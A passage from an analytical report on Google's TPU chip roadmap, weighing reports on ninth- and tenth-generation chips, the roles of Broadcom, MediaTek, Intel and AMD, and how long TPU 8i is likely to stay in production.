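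A second supplier matters more if Google's plans are as large as analysts think. *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (TechSpot, 2026) reports an estimate nearly five times the annual rate implied by Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 TPUs for May to July. Intel's three million would be a fifth of the 15 million. *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) adds that such volumes could push Google to use Intel's chip factories too. This is an analyst's inference from the volume, which is much weaker evidence than a reported order.

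#### Matching code names to generations

Analysts often number a chip before Google does, so reports can link one code name to different generations, just as they linked Zebrafish to different eighth-generation chips. The design partner and expected date usually identify a chip more reliably than the number. The delayed chip in the October reports is probably Triggerfish, since both are ninth-generation projects with MediaTek.

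Humufish is another code name in circulation for a future TPU. It may refer to a separate chip or to the same project as Triggerfish, so a report about Humufish shouldn't count as evidence about Triggerfish unless its other details match.

The reports also differ on the chips. MADBOXPC describes one ninth-generation chip for both training and inference, but an unverified roadmap published in November lists a "TPU v9t", which suggests a separate training chip because Google used the letter "t" for its eighth-generation training chip. Google may have changed its plans, or the roadmap may just follow the old naming.

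### Competition for the tenth generation

That roadmap also includes a "TPU v10t". EconoTimes' *Google’s TPU v10t Roadmap Points to a 512GB HBM5 Design in 2028* (2026) reports that the chip would have 512 gigabytes of HBM5 and use TSMC's A14 manufacturing process and Intel's EMIB-T packaging. Its schedule ends in the fourth quarter of 2028. It would have 2.4 times the memory of TPU 8t. The roadmap describes MediaTek's design role only as "potential".

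The date for the tenth generation looks optimistic. If the ninth first ships in early 2028, the tenth would follow within a year, on a newer manufacturing process and with a new type of memory. Google could develop the two in parallel, but a problem with EMIB in the ninth could then delay the tenth as well.

*Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) reported in August that Google's growing list of partners had started a debate about whether Broadcom and MediaTek would lose orders. AMD is one possible partner. TechRadar quotes an August client note from SemiAnalysis that cites "market chatter" about a tenth-generation TPU project between Google and AMD, possibly with AMD processor cores in the same package.

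TPU 8tx shows that Google and AMD can work together, but its AMD processors sit in separate sockets, and AMD had no announced part in designing the TPU. Mujtaba also describes a processor inside the TPU package as the main feature of Triggerfish. Google may plan this design for both generations, or one of the reports may be wrong about the generation number or the partner.

Google appears to want several suppliers, which would help it negotiate lower prices and make it less dependent on any one company's schedule.

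### Broadcom's long-term agreement

The evidence for Broadcom's position is firmer. In its April 2026 filing, Broadcom disclosed two agreements with Google: a long-term agreement on future TPUs and one covering networking and components for Google's AI racks.

Only the agreement on networking and components has an end date of 2031. It could bring Broadcom revenue even from racks with MediaTek's TPUs, since those racks need networking too.

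The TPU agreement makes it likely that Broadcom is working on at least one chip after TPU 8i, but it doesn't mean Broadcom will build every generation or every version within a generation. Google was already using MediaTek for TPU 8t when Broadcom announced the agreement, so a tenth generation with several suppliers would be consistent with the agreement.

Tan said in September that the agreement means tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year, which could describe either growth or a decline. HSBC's forecast of Google's share implies that Google bought about $9.5 billion of XPUs from Broadcom between May and July, or $38 billion at an annual rate, so purchases could fall by almost half and still reach $20 billion. Tan said separately that Google's purchases would continue to grow, but two months later Kuo reported that Google had cut its 2027 order for Broadcom-designed TPUs by 20%.

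### How long TPU 8i is likely to stay in production

The table puts the expected dates in order and gives the kind of evidence for each.

| When | What | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | General availability of TPU 8i and TPU 8t | Company statement, Google |
| January 2027 | Tape-out of the ninth-generation chip | Press report citing investors |
| During 2027 | Qualification of TPU 8tx | Press report |
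| During 2027 | Five gigawatts of TPU 8i for Anthropic | Company forecast, Broadcom |
| First quarter of 2028 | First ninth-generation shipments | Press report citing investors |
| During 2028 | Intel packages more than 3 million TPUs | Press report |
| Fourth quarter of 2028 | End of the schedule for TPU v10t | Unverified roadmap |

Broadcom expects to deliver TPU 8i to Anthropic in 2027, so the chip should stay in production throughout that year, whatever happens to the ninth generation. If the ninth generation first ships in early 2028, that will be 17 to 23 months after TPU 8i's first production shipments.

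The first shipments of a ninth-generation chip wouldn't immediately replace TPU 8i. Ironwood entered production in the second half of 2025 but reached large volumes only in 2026, and a ninth-generation chip with new packaging and memory could take at least as long to do so. In that case, Google and Anthropic would still need TPU 8i, or TPU 8i Max, for much of 2028. Tan expects Anthropic to add ten gigawatts that year, an average of 2.5 per quarter, and the first of that capacity would almost have to use eighth-generation chips.

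A three-week delay would barely change this, but a delay of two or three quarters could keep TPU 8i in high-volume production until the end of 2028 or into 2029. Broadcom would benefit because its own chip would fill the gap left by MediaTek's late one. But Broadcom may have a ninth-generation inference chip on an unreported schedule, and that chip could replace TPU 8i sooner.

A delay to the ninth generation also wouldn't let Broadcom make many more TPU 8i chips each month. TPU 8i probably uses TSMC's CoWoS packaging and an older type of HBM, while the ninth generation is due to use Intel's packaging and HBM4E, so postponing it would free little of the packaging and memory that TPU 8i needs. TPU 8i would stay in production longer and would spend that extra time competing with Nvidia's Rubin and its successors, with less than half of Rubin's memory bandwidth per chip.
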